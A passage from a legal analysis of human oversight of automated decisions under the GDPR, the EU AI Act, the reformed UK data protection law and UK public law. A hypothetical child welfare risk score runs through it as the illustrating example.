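| The software cannot overwrite an adviser's correction | An updated score cannot close a referral that a supervisor has accepted |
| Advisers see an explanation of the result and can ask a designated colleague to check it | Staff can ask an analyst to check a surprising score |
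| The service tracks corrections and steps in if advisers routinely accept the score | Managers check how often each team departs from the score |
| Advisers record jobseekers' disagreement, and each office has an ombudsperson | Staff record the family's objections, and an independent person handles complaints |

NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, lists several of the same safeguards. It also suggests a statute, as well as an accessible remedy at every employment office, which would address the exception for decisions authorised by law. An agency with such a statute would be in a stronger position if a court ruled that its staff relied too heavily on the software.

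The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). An appeal would matter more for the law than for AMAS, because the project was over and the AMS had already had to delete the system's data (VOL.AT, *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*).

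### Good procedures and actual reliance

The test in *SCHUFA* is how far the outcome depends on the score, whereas the Austrian court in 2025 mainly considered what the employment service had done to help advisers reach their own view. These approaches are compatible if training, scrutiny and records show that the score is not decisive, but such evidence is only indirect. Supervisors who are well trained and allowed to overrule the software may still follow it in nearly every case because they are busy or afraid of being blamed if a child is hurt. Under *SCHUFA*, the score could then be a prohibited decision despite the training.

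Mueller's *Transparenz und Informationsrechte* summarises the 2025 ruling as finding that AMS staff take the final decision and can depart from the score. Those two points alone would not take a decision outside Article 22, since both were also true of the lenders in *SCHUFA*. The ruling's details are more persuasive, especially the interviews and the monitoring of corrections.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports on automation bias. The court replied that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive, given their instructions and the controls on its use. The court's finding was partly a prediction, because the AMS had piloted the system but never made it mandatory. It also seems generous to the AMS, because the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, and a lack of evidence that staff defer to a score does not demonstrate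 that they think independently.

Of the Austrian safeguards, monitoring is the most relevant to the question in *SCHUFA*, because it records what staff actually do. But the number of corrections is hard to interpret on its own, because staff may make few corrections when the scores are usually right. An agency would learn more from cases in which other evidence contradicted the score. For example, it could check whether supervisors accepted or closed low-scoring referrals that mentioned an unexplained injury. The agency could also ask experienced staff to decide a sample of cases without seeing the scores, and compare the results.

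*SCHUFA* also leaves families without rights under Article 22 when a score strongly influences a social worker but is not decisive. *When is a decision automated?* argues that legal definitions fail to capture systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them. It proposes complementing the GDPR and the AI Act with a classification that would identify the fundamental rights at stake in each use.

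### The Dutch authority's guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has published practical guidance on "meaningful human intervention" for organisations that want their staff to have a real influence on decisions. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the guidance in July 2025, after a public consultation. As the authority uses the term, "intervention" includes a human's part in making the original decision. The guidance is meant to promote careful decisions and prevent unintentional exclusion or discrimination, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice. The guidance covers working conditions as well as formal powers, including whether reviewers have enough time and knowledge and whether the software's design makes it hard to disagree.

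The consultation showed that organisations were uncertain about the law itself. According to the authority's summary, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), respondents asked what counts as a "decision", when a decision significantly affects someone and what legal status the guidance would have. Some suggested that an organisation's data protection officer could help check that human involvement is meaningful. The guidance is an aid and cannot change the meaning of Article 22. An agency that follows it will find it easier to show that its human review is more than a formality, but may still need evidence that the score is not decisive.

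In an opinion of October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had already accepted that public bodies may use automated risk selection to choose people for further checks without specific legislation, if a human then meaningfully assesses whether the case should have consequences for the person. The body must also investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The authority repeated these conditions to the Dutch tax administration in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*. Members of parliament also questioned whether public bodies should be able to profile people without specific legislation, and Van Marum and Struycken (2025), the state secretaries responsible, replied in July 2025.

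On the authority's reading, an agency could use software to flag Maya's referral without a special law, as long as a social worker properly assessed the referral before anyone visited her home or questioned her mother. This reasoning is weaker for referrals the software does not flag. If staff read only the flagged ones and Maya's is not among them, the agency has in effect closed her case by software alone.

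## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a human takes a meaningful part in a decision. The EU AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) has no such cut-off, because it regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply and use them. If a system is high-risk, people must oversee it even if a human makes every final decision. Even if Maya's supervisor read each referral in full and departed from the score whenever she disagreed, her agency would still have duties under the Act.

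The Act does not replace the GDPR. Even an agency that properly oversees a high-risk system still needs a valid exception under Article 22 of the GDPR before it lets the system make a significant decision alone. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, or later for many systems that public authorities already use.

### How a use becomes high-risk

The Act's high-risk rules cover only AI systems, which broadly means software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that some automated decision-making software falls outside this definition. The definition probably excludes a rule that a person wrote to forward out-of-area referrals, but it covers a risk score that a developer derived from past cases by machine learning.

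AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can be high-risk. For public services, the more important route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must match a specific use listed within one of these areas, such as evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. Annex III does not name child protection, and it is uncertain how far its entries cover tools that score referrals. We assume for now that the score in Maya's case falls within one of those entries.

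Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that human involvement does not change that purpose. A provider therefore cannot take a system off the high-risk list by requiring a human to approve each result.

The Commission also proposes to treat several AI modules as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision. If one module extracted facts from old files and another turned them into Maya's score, both would be part of a high-risk system. An agency could not avoid this classification by outsourcing, because the public-sector entries in Annex III also cover organisations acting on a public authority's behalf, such as a charity that assesses families for the agency.

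These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. National authorities are still expected to follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

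### The exemption for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough. The Commission reads them narrowly in its draft guidelines. The table adapts the Commission's examples, which mostly concern visas and public benefits, to child welfare.

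| Condition in Article 6(3) | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Converting scanned letters to text and filing them in fixed folders | Ranking records or marking some as "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging a contradiction in a finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding unusual closed cases for a human to re-examine | Proposing an outcome in a live case |
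| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a type of case | Recommending what to do about a particular family |

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. The European Commission applies the GDPR's definition of profiling. Sorting children by age would not normally count as profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgment about them, but Maya's risk score does. Even though a supervisor reads the file afterwards, the score's provider could not claim the exemption on the ground that the score is merely preparatory.

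This rule could also affect the tools an agency uses to check its own staff. Software that compared past decisions to find unusual ones might meet the third condition. But in one of the Commission's examples, a recruitment tool that looks for inconsistent decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics cannot use the exemption because it profiles the recruiters. An agency could avoid the problem by using an ordinary spreadsheet to count how often each team departs from the score.

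Providers themselves decide whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before they market the system, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the registration form. Providers must still state which condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons. An agency that buys an exempt tool would be wise to ask the provider for the full assessment, since the public entry will not include that reasoning.

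### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
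- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The provider of a risk-scoring model might tell staff that the model ignores what the child has said, and show them which facts raised or lowered the score. It might also let a supervisor accept a low-scoring referral with one click. The provider can build such measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the software could hide the score until the supervisor has recorded her first impression, or the provider could instruct the agency to have a colleague recheck a sample of closed referrals.

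Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still be subject to it. A warning on the screen might satisfy a lenient reading of this provision without changing anyone's decisions.

Article 14 also does not require a human to check every output. Depending on the risks, effective oversight could mean a supervisor who reads each referral or an operator who watches for anomalies across thousands of them. The Act therefore does not guarantee that anyone will read the teacher's report about Maya. If nobody does, and the software in effect closes her case, the family must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR for protection.

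The Act requires two-person verification only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent, trained and authorised people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act does not require a second reviewer when a child welfare agency opens an investigation because of a risk score, although national child protection law may.

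### What the deployer must do

Article 26 also places duties on deployers, because an override button is of little use to a supervisor who has no time to consider using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file, but the Act sets no maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

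Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A public authority must register its use of the system and may not use one that the provider has failed to register.

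People affected by a decision have a right to know that the deployer used a high-risk system, even if the system only assisted a human. This fills a gap in the GDPR, because a controller could read the GDPR's information duties narrowly and tell people nothing about its software when a human takes part in the decision, as Levitina points out in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. Under Article 26, the agency would have to tell Maya's mother that it had used the score, but the notice would not have to explain how the score works.

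*Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, observes that the Act is clear about its aims but much less clear about what deployers in particular must do. The May draft guidance covers only classification, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission will publish separate guidance on compliance, which should help. The July amendment added Article 26 to the provisions this compliance guidance must cover.

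The same amendment also weakened Article 4, which used to require all providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires training for staff who oversee high-risk systems. If an agency's transcription tool is not high-risk, only the Article 4 duty, of these two, covers the social workers who use it.

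A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its authorities may fine public bodies.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers nearly all the uses in Annex III. The deployer must describe:

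- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how it will put human oversight into practice;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

A child welfare agency would have to consider both parents and children. A threshold that sends more families to investigation may protect some children but subject other families to unnecessary home visits. Investigating fewer families risks leaving some children unprotected. The assessment should make the agency address this choice before the first referral arrives. The agency must then report the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment if circumstances change.

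The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, and much of its content overlaps with the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Parliament and Council now let deployers refer to the data protection assessment or copy parts of it. They also told the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, to produce a questionnaire to simplify the task. These measures save work, but an agency could copy its data protection assessment without considering rights that have little to do with data, such as the right to family life.

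The Commission and the EU's data protection authorities are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, reported in March that a draft would appear within months. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* still described the draft as forthcoming and a final version as possible by the end of the year. Agencies would benefit most from guidance on whether oversight that satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act also counts as meaningful involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. The tests differ, since Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do and *SCHUFA* concerns how far the outcome depends on the score.

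### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision about them that was based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

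Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. Suppose a social worker decides to investigate Maya's family after reading the file and a "high" score. If the social worker's involvement is meaningful and the score is not decisive, Maya's mother probably cannot use the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic. Under Article 86, she could still learn that the score prompted the agency to reopen the file and that the social worker then relied mainly on the bruise.

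The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so the GDPR remains the main route for solely automated decisions. EU or national law can also create exceptions, which a legislature might use to protect a child's confidential account. Article 86 does not entitle anyone to a new decision. A mother who learns that the score behind an investigation relied on another tenant's police record would have to challenge the investigation under national administrative law or the GDPR's rules on accuracy.

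### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the Act's bans, and the AI literacy duty in its original form |
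| 2 August 2026 | Provisions without a date of their own, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27 for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system put on the market before 2 December 2027 until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as taking full effect in 2028, but an agency with an older system could have two more years.

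The concession also extends to new customers. According to a recital, once a provider has lawfully supplied one unit of a system, later units of the same type and model are also covered, as long as the design stays the same. An agency could therefore buy a risk-scoring product in 2029 and have no oversight duties under Article 26 until August 2030 if another agency had bought the same product in 2027. A competing product first sold in 2028 would have to comply immediately.

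Article 86 is in a part of the Act that the amendment did not postpone, so on its wording the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. It is hard to see how anyone could use it yet, because the right concerns high-risk systems and the provision that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Maya's mother could argue that the legislature would have postponed Article 86 if it had wanted to delay the right, but the agency would probably have the better argument. Even after December 2027, the agency could rely on the concession for older systems.

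### Whether the oversight has to work

Critics accept that the Act requires more than the presence of a human, but doubt that its requirements are enough. Levitina argues that neither the GDPR nor the Act requires a continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective. Reviewers may trust a system too much or too little, or add biases of their own. Levitina proposes that organisations set performance standards for reviewers and include the reviewers themselves in impact assessments. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar concern among practitioners that people do not always judge AI outputs well, partly because they cannot always see how a model reached its result.

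Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before marketing them, using measures and thresholds defined in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets all the Act's technical requirements, including effective human oversight under Article 14. For example, a provider could give experienced social workers a set of old referrals, some with deliberately wrong scores, and measure how many errors they catch. If they caught hardly any, the provider would struggle to show that people can oversee the system effectively.

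However, the Act does not expressly require a test of this kind, and a provider might test only the accuracy of the software. Technical standards could close this gap by specifying how to test oversight with real users. Such a standard would have considerable influence, because providers that follow officially recognised standards are presumed to comply with the Act. But delays to these standards led the EU to postpone the duties. Outside biometrics, providers of Annex III systems also assess their own compliance, with no independent body to question a weak test.

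Testing by the provider also cannot show how staff behave at a particular agency. Social workers may catch most errors when reviewing twenty referrals in a quiet room, but far fewer when reviewing forty on a Friday afternoon. The Act requires providers to collect information about a system's performance after sale, but the July amendment replaced a planned binding template for this monitoring with guidance, due by September 2027.

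The criticism is therefore strongest for deployers. They must choose qualified overseers, monitor the system and describe their oversight arrangements, but no provision requires them to measure how often the overseers notice a mistake. An agency would breach Article 26 if its supervisors approved every score because they lacked the time or authority to do otherwise. A breach would be much harder to prove if the supervisors were trained, authorised and well supported but still approved nearly every score.

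## UK rules on automated decisions since February 2026

The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. The government has long promised an AI bill, but none had appeared when Privacy Laws & Business published its *UK Report November 2026*. Legal requirements for human oversight therefore come mainly from data protection law and, for public bodies, general public law.

Until February 2026 the UK's Article 22 closely resembled the EU's. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February. Controllers used to need one of three exceptions to take a solely automated significant decision. They can now take most of these decisions without one if they provide safeguards. The law still restricts decisions that use special category data.

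### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The old article did not contain the word "meaningful", so regulators had to argue that token human involvement did not count. The test for a significant decision has not changed.

Anyone who assesses the human's involvement must also consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result. The Act does not specify how much reliance is too much. A supervisor who reads Maya's score together with the teacher's report is better able to explain or challenge it than one whose screen shows little except the score.

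This duty gives families an argument similar to the one that succeeded in *SCHUFA*, where the Court of Justice treated a decisive score as itself a decision. UK courts may consider that judgment but need not follow it, because it dates from after Brexit. Article 22A also focuses on how the controller took the decision, so the new articles probably do not apply when a supervisor studies the whole file, even if the score influenced her.

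The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 explains what it expects of the human. A person involved in a decision should:

- review it at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

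The human should apply these criteria to every decision, so the ICO rejects spot checks. Designing the software does not count as taking part in a decision, because the designers finish their work long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. Only entering the data does not count either. If a social worker types the teacher's concerns into a form and software then closes the referral, the social worker has not taken part in the decision.

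The human involvement must also come before the controller applies the decision, while the human can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO considers those decisions solely automated. In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and the decision has meaningful human involvement because a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

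The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. Under the draft, human involvement "must" be active and come early enough, but the human only "should" meet the five criteria. An agency could therefore argue that it had complied without meeting all five, though it would need a good explanation.

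The last criterion may also be too weak. The ICO's draft mentions only the data and factors on which the decision was based, whereas the EU's data protection authorities expect a reviewer to take other factors into account. A supervisor who saw only the data the software used could meet the ICO's criterion and still not know that the score didn't account for Maya's bruise.

### Decisions that the law still restricts

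Article 22B contains two restrictions. The table compares them with the old rule.

| Data or lawful basis used | Before 5 February 2026 | Since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No special category data | Needed a contract, a law or explicit consent | Allowed with safeguards |
| Some special category data | Needed one of those exceptions, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent to all the personal data used, or else a contract or law plus a substantial public interest |
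| Recognised legitimate interests | This lawful basis did not exist | Forbidden |

Suppose a council lets software allocate places at a holiday club, using only household income and distance from the venue. The council no longer needs a law that specifically authorises a solely automated decision, although it still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data. If the software also considers whether a parent has depression, a rule much like the old one applies.

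The restriction applies even if the controller uses only a small amount of special category data or infers it (ICO, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*). A controller that relies on a contract or a law must also meet one of 23 substantial public interest conditions. One of these covers the safeguarding of children, so a child welfare agency's main difficulty would be finding a law that requires or authorises the automated decision.

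The consent condition has become slightly stricter. Under the old rule, an insurer making a decision that was necessary for a contract could obtain explicit consent for the health data alone. On the wording of Article 22B, the customer's consent must now cover all the personal data used in the decision. Otherwise, the insurer has to show a substantial public interest.

The second restriction is that controllers cannot base solely automated significant decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a lawful basis that the 2025 Act added to the UK GDPR. The ICO notes in *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* that this is the only lawful basis controllers cannot use for such decisions. It lets organisations use data for purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, without weighing them against the person's interests. One of these purposes is to protect people from harm or neglect if they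 need extra support, according to the law firm Wiggin.

A charity might rely on this basis to record a concern about a child, but it could not rely on it to let software alone decide whether to offer the family help. The restriction matters less to child welfare agencies, because the ICO advises public authorities to keep using the "public task" basis for their official functions, as National Law Review reports. The restriction also covers only processing by or for the decision-maker, so if the charity passed its concern to an agency, the charity's lawful basis would probably not restrict the agency's decision.

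### The four safeguards

Article 22C applies to every solely automated significant decision that uses personal data, including those that a law authorises. The controller must have measures in place that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention;
- let the person contest it.

The first of these requires more than the general notices that organisations publish about their use of data. The ICO expects an explanation of the particular decision, including which factors contributed, whether the controller used profiling and whether another organisation's data affected the result. When it communicates the decision, the controller must also explain how to challenge it. To make these explanations possible, the ICO recommends software that keeps an audit trail of the main steps towards each decision.

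If the agency used software alone to refuse Maya's family a support service, it would have to tell her mother why without waiting for her to ask. Her mother might learn that the software had used an old housing record listing two working adults at her address. She could then send proof that only she and Maya live there.

Human intervention takes place after the decision, but the reviewer needs much the same authority and training as a person involved beforehand. The reviewer should also see all the relevant data and consider any new evidence, as under the EU guidelines. The ICO adds that controllers should monitor the results, because the software may be faulty if reviewers regularly change its decisions.

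The controller must respond to a challenge without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month. Article 22C does not suspend the decision in the meantime. Maya's family could therefore go without the service for up to three months while the agency considered a complex challenge.

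### Ministers' powers and the rules for police

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement is or is not meaningful. The Secretary of State has a similar power over which decisions have a "similarly significant" effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

Ministers could use these powers to strengthen or weaken the law. They could provide that a reviewer who spends only seconds on each case is not meaningfully involved, or that a quick approval by a qualified official counts as meaningful involvement. In the second case, the people affected would lose all four safeguards. Ministers can also add to the safeguards or specify measures that do not satisfy them, but they cannot use that power to amend Article 22C itself.

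Police and other law enforcement bodies follow sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the same section of the 2025 Act inserted. These cover only decisions with an adverse effect. A solely automated decision that uses sensitive data needs either explicit consent to the use of all the data or a law that requires or authorises the decision, with no separate test of substantial public interest. The police can withhold the four safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect other people's rights. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services have a looser rule, under which a decision is not "entirely automated" if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

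### The unfinished guidance and code

The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. In August, Arnold & Porter still expected the final version that summer (*UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions with the same role and powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). It still uses the initials ICO. In its online advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, and there is no sign that it has published the final text since.

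Organisations therefore have to work with draft guidance. The ICO is keeping its previous guidance available as a PDF until the new version is final, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026). The draft is the better guide to the current law, even though its details may change, because the older guidance explains a rule that Parliament has repealed.

The ICO must also produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The government promised the code while the 2025 Act was going through Parliament (ICO, *AI and biometrics strategy update*, 2026). The regulations that require the code came into force on 12 May 2026 and say it must cover children's data. Courts will have to take the code into account where relevant, and the ICO must consider it when enforcing the law. An agency that ignored the code would not automatically break the law, but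 its position would be harder to defend.

In the spring, Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) anticipated an ICO code in 2026, but by August Arnold & Porter did not expect it to take effect until 2027. In October the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Rijo reports that the answers will inform the code.

### The debate over the reform

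The government considered the old rules too complex. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, it wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles to innovation and efficiency while keeping robust safeguards against unfairness. Leiu quotes its description of the new law as a "more permissive framework". Automated decisions can be faster and more consistent than human ones, and a council with a long waiting list might help families sooner if software handled the straightforward applications.

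The evidence that the old Article 22 held organisations back is fairly weak. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 34% of larger firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting new technology, although that figure covers regulation in general. The assessment also reports that the Department for Work and Pensions expects algorithms that detect benefit fraud to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, but the department published that estimate in 2023, when the old rule was still in force.

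Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported taking solely automated decisions in 2024, though 10% of large firms did. The ICO suggests that many organisations keep a human in the process and describe their software as "decision support". If so, the reform may encourage some of them to remove the human, since they no longer need an exception to do so.

The main objection to the reform is that it moves the burden from the organisation to the individual. A bank or council used to have to justify a solely automated decision before taking it. Now the person affected often has to notice a mistake and challenge it afterwards. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026). In survey evidence the ICO cites, 91%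 of UK adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human involvement.

A right to challenge decisions does little to help Maya if software wrongly closes her referral. Child welfare files usually contain health information, so the restriction on special category data will often still prevent such a decision. But her protection should not depend on whether her mother has a medical condition.

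Defenders of the reform can reply that the old prohibition had wide exceptions and that people now have a clearer right to an explanation. Leiu observes that the length of the ICO's draft shows how many requirements remain. This defence is reasonable for a customer who has been refused a loan and can read the explanation, gather documents and complain. It also depends on somebody enforcing the safeguards.

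The ICO can fine organisations up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but critics doubt that it will use its powers. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* says that the ICO took "regulatory action" in only one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. That count may leave out cases that ended with informal advice. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported a threat of legal action over the ICO's new way of sorting complaints, which critics compared to a "digital bin". People can also take a controller to court themselves, but many families in contact with child welfare agencies have little money for legal costs.

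### Public-law limits when a human decides

Article 22C does not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if software strongly influenced the result. A public body must still use its powers lawfully, and a person affected can ask a court to review whether it did. In a judicial review, the court usually examines how the body reached its decision. If it finds a serious error, it will normally cancel the decision and leave the body to decide again.

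When Parliament gives a power to a particular body or official, nobody else may exercise it without legal authority. Since *Carltona* (1943), courts have accepted that civil servants can act for ministers. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets councils delegate their functions to committees, officers and other local authorities, but does not mention software.

Parliament has sometimes expressly authorised decisions by computer. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to take benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tax tribunal held that a penalty was invalid because a computer had issued it and the statute required an officer to do so. Parliament then allowed the tax authority, in the Finance Act 2020, to use computers for its officers' functions.

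These examples suggest that a public body takes a risk if it uses software to exercise a statutory discretion without express authority. The body could argue that the software is only a tool and that the officials who chose it remain responsible. That argument is convincing for a calculator that applies a fixed benefit rate, but less so for a risk score that determines whether a child's circumstances justify an investigation, because that question requires judgment. A supervisor who approves every score may create the same problem, since she has the power to decide but leaves the decision to the software.

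Under the **duty to inquire**, an official must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. The rule comes from *Tameside* (1976). A minister had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time. He knew that teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but had not found out whether the council could manage without them. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against him.

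Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty extends to the software behind an official's decision. If an agency relies heavily on a risk score, its staff would need to know the facts of the family's case and whether the tool is reliable and suitable for the purpose. A supervisor might have to ask whether anyone has tested the tool on local families, or whether its developers trained it on another country's records.

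Public bodies choose how far to investigate under this duty, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. According to Huq, the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough for decisions that depend on AI, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because a system's reliability matters more to a rational decision as officials rely on it more. Craig's approach would give families more certainty, because under Huq's an agency could still defend a fairly superficial check by arguing that another reasonable agency might have done the same.

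**The equality duty.** Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. The police had used cameras in public places to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after the cameras had operated near him twice.

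The court found a breach because the police had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software performed worse for people of a particular race or sex, although there was no clear evidence that it was biased. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty. The police also pointed out that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. The court did not consider this enough, since humans also make mistakes, particularly when identifying people.

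*Bridges* is therefore useful to families who cannot rely on Article 22C. Even if a social worker reads every file carefully, the agency must still investigate whether its risk score treats disabled parents or particular ethnic groups unfairly. A supplier's assurance that the tool is fair would probably not be enough without some evidence. But the duty concerns the process, so an agency that had properly investigated a disparity could still keep the tool, unless using it amounted to unlawful discrimination.

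The court also found that the police's use of facial recognition interfered with the right to private life without an adequate legal framework, because police policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. An agency that lets each team choose which families to score without written criteria could face a similar argument.

Article 21 of the UK GDPR gives people the **right to object** to the use of their data, including for profiling, whether or not a human makes the final decision. The right applies if the controller relies on the public task or legitimate interests basis. The person must give reasons that relate to their own situation. The controller must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims.

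Maya's mother could object to the risk score because it used records about a former partner who no longer has contact with the family. The agency would have a strong reason to keep investigating the bruise, but it would find it harder to show a compelling need to keep scoring the family if a social worker could assess Maya just as well without the score.

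## Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal policy that governs how Canada's federal government uses automated decisions. The Treasury Board introduced it in 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. The latest amendment, on 24 June 2025, was meant to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

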